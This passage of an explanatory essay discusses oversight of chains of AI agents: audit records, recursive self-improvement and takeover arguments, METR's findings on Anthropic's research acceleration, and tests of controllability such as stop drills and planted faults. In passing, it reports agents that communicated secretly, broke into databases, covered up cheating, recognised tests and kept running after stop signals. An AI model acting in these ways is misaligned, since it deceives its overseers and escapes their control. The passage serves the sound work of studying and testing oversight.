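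European law on this is incomplete. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but a business that lost a week's sales because of the invoice bug would have to rely on its contract with the firm.

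Liability also affects what firms choose to record. A detailed purpose record could help a firm defend itself, but it could also prove that Marsh accepted a flawed task after reading it for two minutes, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping less. The product directive gives firms a reason to keep more, since a court may presume that a product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This presumption doesn't help much if the maker never created the evidence, so logging duties and liability rules work better together.

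### Privacy, cost and empty reasons

A record that traces work back to a person also contains information about that person. Marsh's record contains a customer's words, and the 14 other tickets may include names, addresses or bank details. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that audit records are unusually revealing, since they can include prompts, the agent's reasoning and the data it handled. An auditor can use a shared identifier to connect the steps, but so can others. Even without seeing any content, a partner company could work out from the identifiers how large the firm's workflow is and which agents took part.

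The main proposed remedy is to put only a hash of the content in the shared log and keep the text private. The firm could also use different identifiers for different partners, or encrypt them so that only the auditor can connect them. These measures reduce what outsiders learn, but they don't resolve the conflict over deletion. If the customer behind ticket 48213 asks the firm to erase their data, and the firm deletes the text, nobody can use the remaining hash to find out why the change happened. The firm could keep a short reason with the personal details removed, such as "crash when exporting an invoice", but someone would have to write it, and a model given that job could get it wrong.

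Storage is a small burden compared with people's time. The new text in a 30-step run is roughly 120 kilobytes. All of agent C's runs would take up about 1.2 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. A laboratory with 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would need only 6 to 12 terabytes a week if each were that long. But Marsh's acceptance of the 40 tasks means something only if she spends the 80 minutes a day it takes to read them.

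The most serious objection is that stated purposes can be false or formulaic. A required field invites a stock answer, and "improve customer experience" would fit all 40 changes. Marsh could also accept the whole list in one click, and the record would then name her as the person who decided, although she hadn't really considered the changes. The firm could check for stock answers with little effort by taking ten changes and their reasons, shuffling the reasons and asking the other engineer to match them up again. If the engineer can't, the reasons are too vague to help an auditor. Copying the customer's words avoids stock answers for "why", though the words might come from a ticket that has little to do with the change. A comprehension audit would test whether Marsh understood what she accepted.

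Deliberate falsehood is harder to deal with. Someone who wants to use the firm's agents for their own ends can write a plausible ticket, and the record will preserve it. Comparing the stated purpose with what the agents did helps somewhat. If the ticket is about a crash in the export code and the outside records include a request to the customer database, the mismatch is visible. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't cope with an outside service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. The design also doesn't make the agent's model pursue the right goals. The purpose record could be complete despite any of these failures.

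## Could such loops pass out of human direction altogether?

Purpose records and logs help only while somebody can still act on them. Some researchers think that chains of agents could reach a point where nobody can, perhaps within a few years. The argument has four premises:

1. Once agents can do every step of a job, the work no longer needs a person at each step.
2. Competition rewards organisations that remove people, because people are slow and expensive.
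3. The people who remain read less of the work and gradually understand less of it.
4. Errors and unwanted aims then persist, because nothing outside the loop corrects them.

Even if all four are true, they don't establish the lasting loss of control that people usually infer from them. Suppose both engineers at the five-agent firm go away for a month. Agent B keeps filing tasks, agent C keeps changing the code, and nobody directs any of it. But when the engineers return, they can switch the chain off and, after some cleaning up, direct the work themselves again. Control is lost for good only if something also prevents people from taking the work back. The firm might depend too heavily on the chain, the agents might resist, or a fault might have spread into later systems where nobody can find it. The risk of spreading faults is why AI research worries people more than billing software does.

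### Research that shapes the next researcher

When agent C writes a faulty invoice function, customers get wrong invoices, but agent C stays the same. At an AI company, though, agents help write the code that trains the next model and the programs that grade its answers. If a grading program slightly favours answers that hide uncertainty, the next model learns to hide its uncertainty, and it may then help write the grading program for the model after it.

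The flaw spreads or dies out depending on how often reviewers catch it. Suppose each uncaught flaw in one model introduces 1.5 similar flaws into the next, and reviewers catch half of all flaws. Each flaw then leads to an average of 0.75 flaws in the next model, and after five generations 100 flaws become about 24. If reviewers catch only a fifth, each flaw leads to 1.2, and the 100 become about 250. With these invented numbers, reviewers have to catch a third of the flaws to keep the total steady.

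Anthropic raises this possibility in *When AI builds itself*. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says nobody has reached this stage and that it may never come. If it does, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Anthropic also considers the opposite outcome, in which well-behaved models find safety methods that people have missed, and says this is the part of the future it is least sure about.

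Researchers at a July 2025 workshop expected human oversight to decline as AI takes on more of the research. They also expected faster progress to make it harder for anyone, including the researchers themselves, to notice a dangerous ability or misbehaviour and step in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published their conclusions as *When AI Builds AI*. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in issue 443 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the participants agreed companies were already using AI to speed up AI research. They disagreed a good deal about how fast this would go and how much it would matter, and they wanted better indicators and more openness from the companies.

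Clark cautions that some steps may stay hard for AI. In that case, people would move into those steps and remain in the loop, at least for a time, and progress would be slower.

### How fast the loop is turning

The best measurement comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks until the end of October. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

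Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, guessing that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly and one person's gain isn't the company's gain. But the two figures needn't conflict. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and did nothing for the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

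People are still part of this loop. METR learned that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers and much less from AI working alone, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

METR assessed only Anthropic. Google and OpenAI also report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, but that share alone doesn't show whether their research has sped up.

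Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says recursive self-improvement is already starting across the industry, in a statement that Bodkin and colleagues quote. He means AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a looser sense than the one in *When AI builds itself*. The loop can therefore start in his sense while people still direct the work.

Some of the acceleration may also have an ordinary cause, such as a single new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that an earlier speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three of its four measures fitted a faster trend for these models, and the fourth showed no acceleration. METR likewise thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. But a single new technique couldn't easily explain why AI's estimated contribution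 has grown since then.

### What people still do

If a person still contributed to 35 of the five-agent firm's 40 daily changes, the loop would be far from closed, but the count would not show how much the person contributed to each change. A contribution might be one sentence of instructions or an afternoon of redesign.

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a person has become unnecessary. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic says that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals, in both engineering and research.

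Anthropic's experiments also suggest that judgement is the part of research people still do best. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a poor direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent with the best of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

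People are needed much less where success is easy to measure. Anthropic had a group of agents work on how far a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Many experiments therefore no longer need a person at each step, but people are still needed to decide which experiments are worth doing and whether to believe the results.

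### What competition rewards

Human review becomes a bigger bottleneck as the other steps in a workflow get faster. Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, one of which is a person's review. Dropping the review would save 10 per cent of the time. If agents learn to do the other nine hours of work in six minutes, the job takes 66 minutes, and dropping the review would save 91 per cent of that. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a job that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic reports that it has already run into this limit with code review.

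Amdahl's law implies that human steps will hold progress back. People often find this reassuring, but it also makes removing those steps more tempting every year. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of adopting AI, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Cherny's view that Anthropic is at the third and pushing toward the fourth. At the third stage, people step in only when something looks wrong. At the fourth, people set the general aim while hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither stage includes any check that people understand the work.

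Companies don't always do what competition rewards. Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but held back general release until June to strengthen its safeguards. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says he thinks the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents with misbehaving agents. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

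The evidence on the other side is also strong. METR measured Anthropic's doubled pace during the same weeks in which Amodei was asking for a slowdown. Critics complain that the company has dropped its promise to stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility and argues that a company influences its rivals far more from the front. That may be true, but any leading company could use the same argument to avoid ever slowing down alone. Competition puts strong pressure on companies to remove people from these loops, and the documented exceptions are mostly delays of a few months.

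### What corrects the loop from outside

There is already decent evidence that people read less as agents do more, and some evidence that they lose skill. The argument's weakest premise, at least for an ordinary business, is that nothing outside the loop corrects it. Customers of the five-agent firm complain, faulty invoices don't match the payment provider's records, and a firm that keeps releasing bad software eventually runs out of money. These corrections can be slow and painful, but they don't depend on anyone understanding agent C's code. The corrections work badly when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or when the damage looks like normal variation.

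AI research has fewer corrections of this kind. A model's customers see it only after training, and until then the company relies mainly on tests. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model behave well or only taught it to score well on tests of good behaviour. AI reviewers inside the loop are useful but may not catch enough. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them.

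Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Its supporting claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

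METR's best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion for its models as of July. But it agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was also fairly light because METR worked only from the internal version of the report.

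This is good news about July's models but not about later ones. If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, we need to know how fast they are gaining them. METR reasoned similarly about Anthropic's February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk from the model automating research was very low, but only because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

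By November the margin of safety looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outside evaluators also have to rely on the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the companies METR assesses decide what access it gets. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Competition, which pushes people out of the loop, therefore also limits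 what outsiders can see.

### The slower, economy-wide version

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a sudden takeover or an AI that seeks power. It claims that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that relies on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from AI companies, even if nobody in the government wished people harm.

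The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies that need few workers could spend more on influencing laws, and laws that favour them would speed up the replacement of workers. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. If customers' AI assistants came to write 400 of the five-agent firm's 600 daily tickets, Agent B would set the firm's priorities mostly from what those assistants reported, and a customer who disliked the result would first have to get their own assistant to report the problem.

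One objection is that people don't need to be useful workers to keep their influence. They could still own the companies, vote, and use AI advisers that warn them when a change threatens their interests. If these advisers faithfully serve their users, it isn't obvious why people would end up with a result that nobody wants. This objection is serious, but ownership is very unequal, and property rights and elections rely on institutions that might have less reason to respect them. A person whose adviser recommends slowing down may also lose business to someone who ignores the same advice. Still, for people to lose control, these pressures would have to outweigh their ability to organise, and past societies have sometimes restrained very profitable industries.

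Another objection is that the evidence is thin so far. Clark cites a review by the economist Alex Imas, who found that AI made people more productive in many individual tasks, in some studies by more than half. As of early 2026, these gains hadn't convincingly shown up in national productivity figures. Economies in which AI does most of the work are still a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly gives reasons why such economies would drift away from human interests, because the drift has barely started and can't yet be measured.

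### Which replies weaken the argument

Researchers have observed people reading less of the work, delegating more of it and, at one company, working faster because of AI, but nobody has observed a lasting loss of control. The most alarming dates come from extrapolation. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to start speeding up its own progress in 2027, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an estimate that AI could do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of that year. That estimate extrapolates from the company's internal figures, which cover a short period and aren't based on an agreed method. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, estimates the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano sits on the board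 of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking personally. Mother Jones reports that most people who worry about such risks still expect the extreme ones to be years away.

Some sceptics reply that agents have no aims of their own. This year, agents that OpenAI was testing communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that old risks, such as criminals using powerful software, deserve more attention. Christiano sees the incident as most of the way to a takeover attempt, but agrees that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and showed no ambition to take over completely.

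If the sceptics are right, agents are much less likely to resist when people try to take back control, which removes one route to a lasting loss of control. The biased grading program could still distort the next model, because it can do so without having motives. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would also be largely unaffected, because the pressure it describes comes from markets and governments.

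A shortage of chips, electricity or data could slow the loop, and Anthropic accepts that progress might level off, though it thinks this unlikely. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident. A shortage would mostly delay the problem, since people at a slower laboratory could still be reading less each year. The delay would be valuable if companies used it to build better checks.

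If models never learn to choose research directions well, companies will have a commercial reason to keep people in charge of that choice, and the loop won't pass out of human direction. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from trying things at scale and fixing what breaks, which agents already do well, and that each person would still steer far more work than before. The reply shows that progress could continue with few people, but those people would still choose the goals. The studies of code reviewers give little reason to think these people could tell when the work had strayed from those goals.

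Independent correction is the strongest objection to the argument that such loops could pass out of human direction. The argument fails if something outside the loop reliably finds faults and can stop the work. Ordinary businesses already have a good deal of this correction. Leading laboratories have some, through outside evaluators, but an evaluator that relies on the company for access can't force it to stop.

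People's ability to switch the systems off nearly settles the question for the five-agent firm, because its two engineers could pause all five agents in a morning and go back to fixing bugs by hand, though slowly. It is a much weaker safeguard for AI research. Anthropic says it would probably slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that one company stopping alone would mainly change who leads. A useful pause would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, which would be hard to verify because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

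## How can one test whether such a system is still under control?

The two engineers at the five-agent firm think they could pause all five agents in a morning, but they have never tried. Until they do, they can't know whether agent C's sub-agents would stop along with it, or how many customers agent E would write to in the meantime. Controllability consists of the abilities to see, explain, stop, correct and undo what the agents do. The firm can test each separately, because it may have some and lack others.

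| Ability | Test | Measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Reconstruct what happened in a finished run, and find planted faults | Share of answers right, minutes taken, share of faults found | A missed handoff, or a fault rate too low for the stakes |
| Explain | Say why it happened | Share of reasons right | Wrong reasons, especially confident ones |
| Stop | Unannounced stop drill | Actions taken after the signal | Anything still running after five minutes, or starting again later |
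| Correct | Change an instruction midway, and inject faults at handoffs | Share of corrections obeyed, share of faults contained | An agent follows the old instruction, or a fault reaches customers unnoticed |
| Undo | Restore an earlier state | Time taken, good work lost, effects that remain | A lasting effect that nobody had expected |

The firm's results in the rest of this section are invented to show how the tests work.

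### Reconstructing a finished run

Reid and colleagues recommend periodically picking finished workflows and asking reviewers what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. They also recommend recording how accurate the answers are, how long they take, which handoffs reviewers miss, and how confident reviewers feel.

Someone at the firm picks ten of last quarter's changes at random and gives each engineer five that the other accepted. The engineers have 30 minutes for each change and may search all the firm's records. They answer ten questions about what happened, such as which tickets the task came from and which customers received the change, and five about why, such as why agent B grouped those tickets or why agent C chose that fix.

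Somebody has to work out the right answers first, without the time limit. Two people should then mark the responses separately, because "why" questions leave room for opinion. For their trial of comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues aimed for at least 90 per cent agreement between auditors, which seems a sensible target here too.

Suppose Helen Marsh gets 46 of her 50 factual questions right but only 11 of the 25 about reasons. She can see what the chain did but often can't explain why. Her wrong answers are more worrying if she was sure of them, because she would have acted on them. The firm can check some of the reasons by rerunning C from a corrected handoff.

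The time she takes also matters. C finishes 40 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, so it finishes two or three more while she works out a single run. That delay is acceptable if a faulty change can wait until the next day, but too long if the fault is leaking customer data.

The sample should include runs with nothing wrong, or a reviewer who finds fault with everything will score well. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses this design to score automated diagnosis. Its benchmark has 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, with ten types of injected fault, along with matching runs that contain no fault. A firm could build a small, similar set from its own chain and use it to test both its staff and its tools.

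### Planting known faults

Reconstruction tests what people can work out when they know which run to look at, but in ordinary work they first have to notice that something is wrong. To test this, Reid and colleagues suggest slipping invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of past near misses into the work awaiting approval, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

At the firm, each engineer writes 25 faulty changes for the other to review. Two of the twelve changes they review each day are planted, so the test takes five weeks. The release software needs a hidden list of planted changes so that it never ships one. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) solves a similar problem by adding a header to each injected response, so that logging tools can separate injected faults from real ones.

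Suppose the engineers find 41 of the 50, or 82 per cent. Another 50 faults would probably have given a somewhat different figure, so the firm needs a range as well. With p for the share found, n for the number planted and z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, Wilson's formula gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which comes to about 69 to 90 per cent. Planting 200 faults with the same success rate would narrow the range to about 76 to 87 per cent, but would take 20 weeks at the same pace. The firm should plan around the lower end of the range, since it can't rule out that its reviewers miss three faults in ten.

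The 82 per cent also applies only to changes that the engineers read, which are 30 per cent of the day's output. If faults were spread evenly and nothing else caught them, the engineers would find about a quarter of all faults (0.30 × 0.82). To test all the checks together, the firm should plant faults in C's output before agent D and the monitor check it, and record which layer caught each one. It should also count how many sound changes the reviewers reject, because reviewers who know about the test may simply become more suspicious.

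Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and the most harmful faults may be ones that nobody at the firm has thought of. Planted faults can also look out of place. In one benchmark for failure attribution, clues such as wording gave away the planted errors. Planting two faults a day also makes faults more common than usual, which keeps reviewers alert.

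The mix of faults can distort the result even more. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted faults were plain ones that an ordinary test would expose, and 10 were silent ones that pass the tests. The engineers found 37 of the plain faults and 4 of the silent ones, or 82 per cent overall. The real faults that reach them are mostly silent, so their true detection rate could be closer to 40 per cent than to 82, though ten silent faults are too few to measure it well. Replaying real faults that once slipped through helps, because these have already proved hard to find.

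### Running a stop drill

Suppose 15 runs of agent C are under way, each with two sub-agents, when Marsh presses stop. The runs end at once, but the signal never reaches the 30 sub-agents. Each sub-agent takes four actions a minute, so over the next ten minutes they take 30 × 4 × 10 = 1,200 more actions.

The harm depends on what those sub-agents can do. C's sub-agents only search code and run tests, so the 1,200 actions would mostly waste money. If the sub-agents could also send emails and edit outside systems, and the share of irreversible actions were 0.8 per cent, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about ten of the 1,200 would be irreversible.

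The delay before anyone presses stop can matter more than the time the system then takes to halt. If a monitor raises the alarm after 30 minutes, the delay OpenAI reported in June, and Marsh needs five minutes to decide, the 30 sub-agents will have taken 4,200 actions. A realistic drill therefore begins when the fault begins, at a time the engineers don't know in advance, and sometimes at night.

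The usual remedy for leftover sub-agents is what Reid and colleagues call recursive shutdown. An orchestrator that receives a stop signal sends it to its sub-agents, which pass it to any they have started. Without this, sub-agents can keep running after their parent has ended, with nobody in charge of them.

Software often passes a stop signal down in some cases and not in others. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* documents this for a widely used open-source agent program. Stopping a specific parent run also cancels the sub-agents it started and everything below them, but the ordinary command to abort a chat, given without a run's identifier, doesn't reach them. Sub-agents also carry on when their parent finishes or runs out of time, so a time limit on the parent alone can leave them running without it. If an engineer restarts the program's central process, it automatically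 resumes recently interrupted sub-agents, so restarting the program to end a runaway job could set the job going again.

The screen may not show which agents are still running. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply says that the "Stopped" label is usually just a display fault and the sub-agent is still working, and that interrupting it can start a duplicate. According to Anthropic, a session dispatched in Claude Code keeps running after the user closes the view that lists it. A drill should therefore check the processes and the logs of outside systems.

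*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for environments where people test AI agents, and most of it would also work for a chain in ordinary use. The system records everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the agents can't change the record. When someone gives the stop signal, a controller uses the record to cancel running and queued work, switch off timers and withdraw access. A separate verifier then checks for any remaining processes, pending tasks or active permissions. If the record is incomplete, the firm may have to stop unrelated work too.

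The order of these steps can matter. Lu describes a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. Stopping the agent would trigger that task, so the controller has to disable the program first. B's evening timer poses a simpler version of the problem. If Marsh stops every running agent at 10:30 but forgets the timer, B will file new tasks that evening. The firm should check again the next morning before it counts the drill as a success.

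Automatic expiry is a useful backup because it works even if the signal never arrives. If every sub-agent's permission lapsed after five minutes unless its parent renewed it, the 30 sub-agents could take at most 600 further actions instead of 1,200. A shorter limit would lower this maximum but interrupt more legitimate work when a renewal came late.

Caps on sub-agents limit the size of the problem. If the firm allowed only ten sub-agents at a time, they would take 400 actions in the ten minutes. By default, OpenClaw allows five active sub-agents per session, five levels of sub-agents, and eight running at once. The first two caps alone would allow 3,905 sub-agents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), so the cap on how many run at once matters most.

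Spending caps help much less over ten minutes. If a run of C takes 30 steps and costs 56 cents, 1,200 actions cost about $22, the same as C's work for a whole day. That wouldn't reach a cap set at $50 a day to allow for expensive bugs.

The firm should also test what a forgotten sub-agent is still allowed to do. In Docker's system, an agent can list its background sub-agents and cancel each by its task ID. The tools a sub-agent runs inherit the permissions of the parent's session, so a sub-agent missing from the list could do whatever the parent was allowed to do. Narrowing permissions with each delegation would limit the damage.

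### Correcting work without stopping it

Stopping the chain every time something goes wrong would make it useless, so people also need to be able to change its course. Marsh can test this by changing a limit after C has started work, for example by adding that it must not touch the invoice template. Suppose she does this ten times, and C obeys the new limit before its code change goes out in seven of them. The other three are failures even if the code works, because C acted on an instruction she had withdrawn.

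She should check again after the next evening's run, because a correction may hold for one run and then be missing from the next summary. The agents in AI Village went back to looking for the invented contact list even after people told them it didn't exist.

The firm also needs to know whether the chain can recover from faults by itself. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults where agents and services meet, to see whether the whole system contains them, makes them worse or recovers. These faults could be a missing sub-agent, a corrupted result, a late answer or two tools that contradict each other. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can, for instance, delay the message from a planning agent to a coding agent and mark the delay in the trace, so that engineers can follow its effects.

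*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers ran multi-agent systems more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks and intercepted messages between agents to drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt them. Some runs ended before the chosen message was sent, but 15,882 faults reached their target, and 80.2 per cent of those runs failed.

Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing. The firm faces this problem when agent A drops "only on the old version" from a summary.

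The arrangement of the agents also mattered a good deal. With faults injected, systems that worked in a sequence succeeded in 3.3 per cent of runs, compared with 53.0 per cent for a flat arrangement. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the handoff that carries evidence to the agent making the final check or decision, because the flat arrangement often gave that agent another route to the evidence. At the two earlier points where Zhou and colleagues injected faults, the arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Because the researchers sabotaged these runs, the low figure for sequences is little guide to how often ordinary chains fail, but the results do suggest that agent D needs direct access to the tickets.

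At the firm, testing five kinds of fault at each of four handoffs, ten times each, takes 200 runs. C's part costs 56 cents per run, or about $112 in total. The firm can afford to repeat the test whenever the chain changes, though someone still has to examine the results. A fault counts as contained if C or D reports it, and as a failure if it reaches the release notes unnoticed.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* takes its faults from public GitHub reports, so they reflect which problems people choose to report. The paper recommends using them only as a stress test, and passing this test doesn't certify a chain as safe.

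Injecting faults can also cause harm. Lu points out that when an agent's intended route fails, it will look for another, which might lead out of the test environment. Claude's false police tip came from an automated test with live internet access. The firm should therefore run these tests on a copy of its systems that can't send email or reach outside services, and enforce those limits from outside the copy.

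### Restoring an earlier state

Engineers can return code to any earlier version, but the chain changes more than code, and the firm cannot undo some of its effects.

| What the chain changed | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|
| Code not yet released | Yes, completely |
| A released version | Partly, as customers who installed it keep it until they update |
| Summaries and tasks | Yes, from a saved copy, but it loses good work done since |
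| Emails to customers | No, it can only send a correction |
| Customer data sent outside the firm | No |

In a restoration drill, the engineers take a copy of the firm's systems and try to return it to its state at nine that morning. They record how long it takes, how much good work they lose and which effects remain. If they restore the code but forget the tracker, the task will still be listed as finished although the fix is gone, so nothing will prompt B to file it again. Customers will also still have E's email promising the fix. A drill can reveal such mismatches, which are easy to overlook in a written plan.

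An action is harder to undo if nobody knows whether it happened. For example, agent E's connection may break while it is asking the payment provider for a refund. If E tries again, the customer may get two refunds, and if it assumes success, the customer may get none. Programmers often give each request its own identifier so that the receiving system ignores repeats. They call requests that are safe to repeat "idempotent".

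In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested an agent's software by crashing it at chosen moments and comparing its records with what the target system had received. In 200 cases where the software crashed and then repeated an action, three simpler versions each produced 117 duplicates, and the full version produced none. The full version recorded each action in a ledger before and after it happened, and after a crash it checked the target system to find out what had taken place.

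Removing either safeguard caused problems even when there were no duplicates. Without the ledger and its related checks, none of the 170 actions that changed the target in the relevant tests had a completion record. Without the post-crash check, all 100 known cases stayed ambiguous. The firm could therefore avoid duplicate refunds and still be unable to tell which customers it had refunded.

The full version of these safeguards handled about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete without stored evidence, so when Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. The actions were simple updates to test records on one machine, and these effects could be quite different elsewhere. The firm would probably want full protection for refunds, which are few and costly to get wrong, and something lighter for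 ticket summaries.

Before a chain starts again after a stop or a restoration, Lu recommends checking the configuration and reviewing any saved state that the agents will reuse. If a false claim about data loss remains in B's notes, the restored chain will soon act on it again.

### Testing the whole chain

Testing each agent on its own would miss some of the firm's worst problems. In the out-of-office loop, where automatic replies come back as new tickets, agents A and E would both pass. Reid and colleagues stress that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system, and that failures between agents often need time to develop. A one-day test of the entire chain could also miss the loop, because only about 20 of the 600 tickets would be automatic replies on the loop's first day.

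The experiment by Zhou and colleagues also suggests that better agents don't fix a weak arrangement. In matched cases, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of the failed runs, while switching to a different language model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The comparison covers three model configurations and deliberately damaged messages. The experiment didn't test failures that begin in the model's own reasoning, and a much stronger model could help with those.

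Testing the whole chain is expensive because the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of the five agents could run on any of three models, there would be 3⁵ = 243 versions of the chain. Each version needs repeated tests because behaviour varies from run to run. Ten test days per version, at C's usual $22 a day, would cost about $53,000, excluding the other agents and the time people spend reading the results. Even 30 clean test days would not rule out a serious fault on nearly one day in ten.

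The firm can reduce this work by testing only the version it uses, but a change to any agent then makes the old result less reliable. A model provider may update a model, an engineer may reword B's instructions, or C may begin launching three sub-agents instead of two. Lu hopes teams will be able to reuse evidence from earlier tests and check only what has changed, but says it is still an open research question which findings carry over.

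It can be unclear where the system ends. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's agents in separate test environments found ways to leave each other messages, and that people didn't notice. The five-agent firm's chain arguably includes its customers' email programs, because their automatic replies start new work.

The remaining problem is making the tests realistic. Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between researchers' simplified simulations and real deployments. Simulated customers, for example, seldom send angry, muddled or automatic replies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Lu recommends a monitor that never passes its findings back to the agents, so that they have fewer clues that they are being watched.

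Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions, then making the setting more realistic as confidence grows. The firm could first run the whole chain on old tickets, then on live tickets without releasing anything, and finally on a small share of real customers. Each stage takes longer and tests more than the one before, but problems that appear only at full volume would still not show up until the chain handles every ticket.

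### Measures for automated AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. They are interested in the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Two of the metrics most directly extend the tests above.

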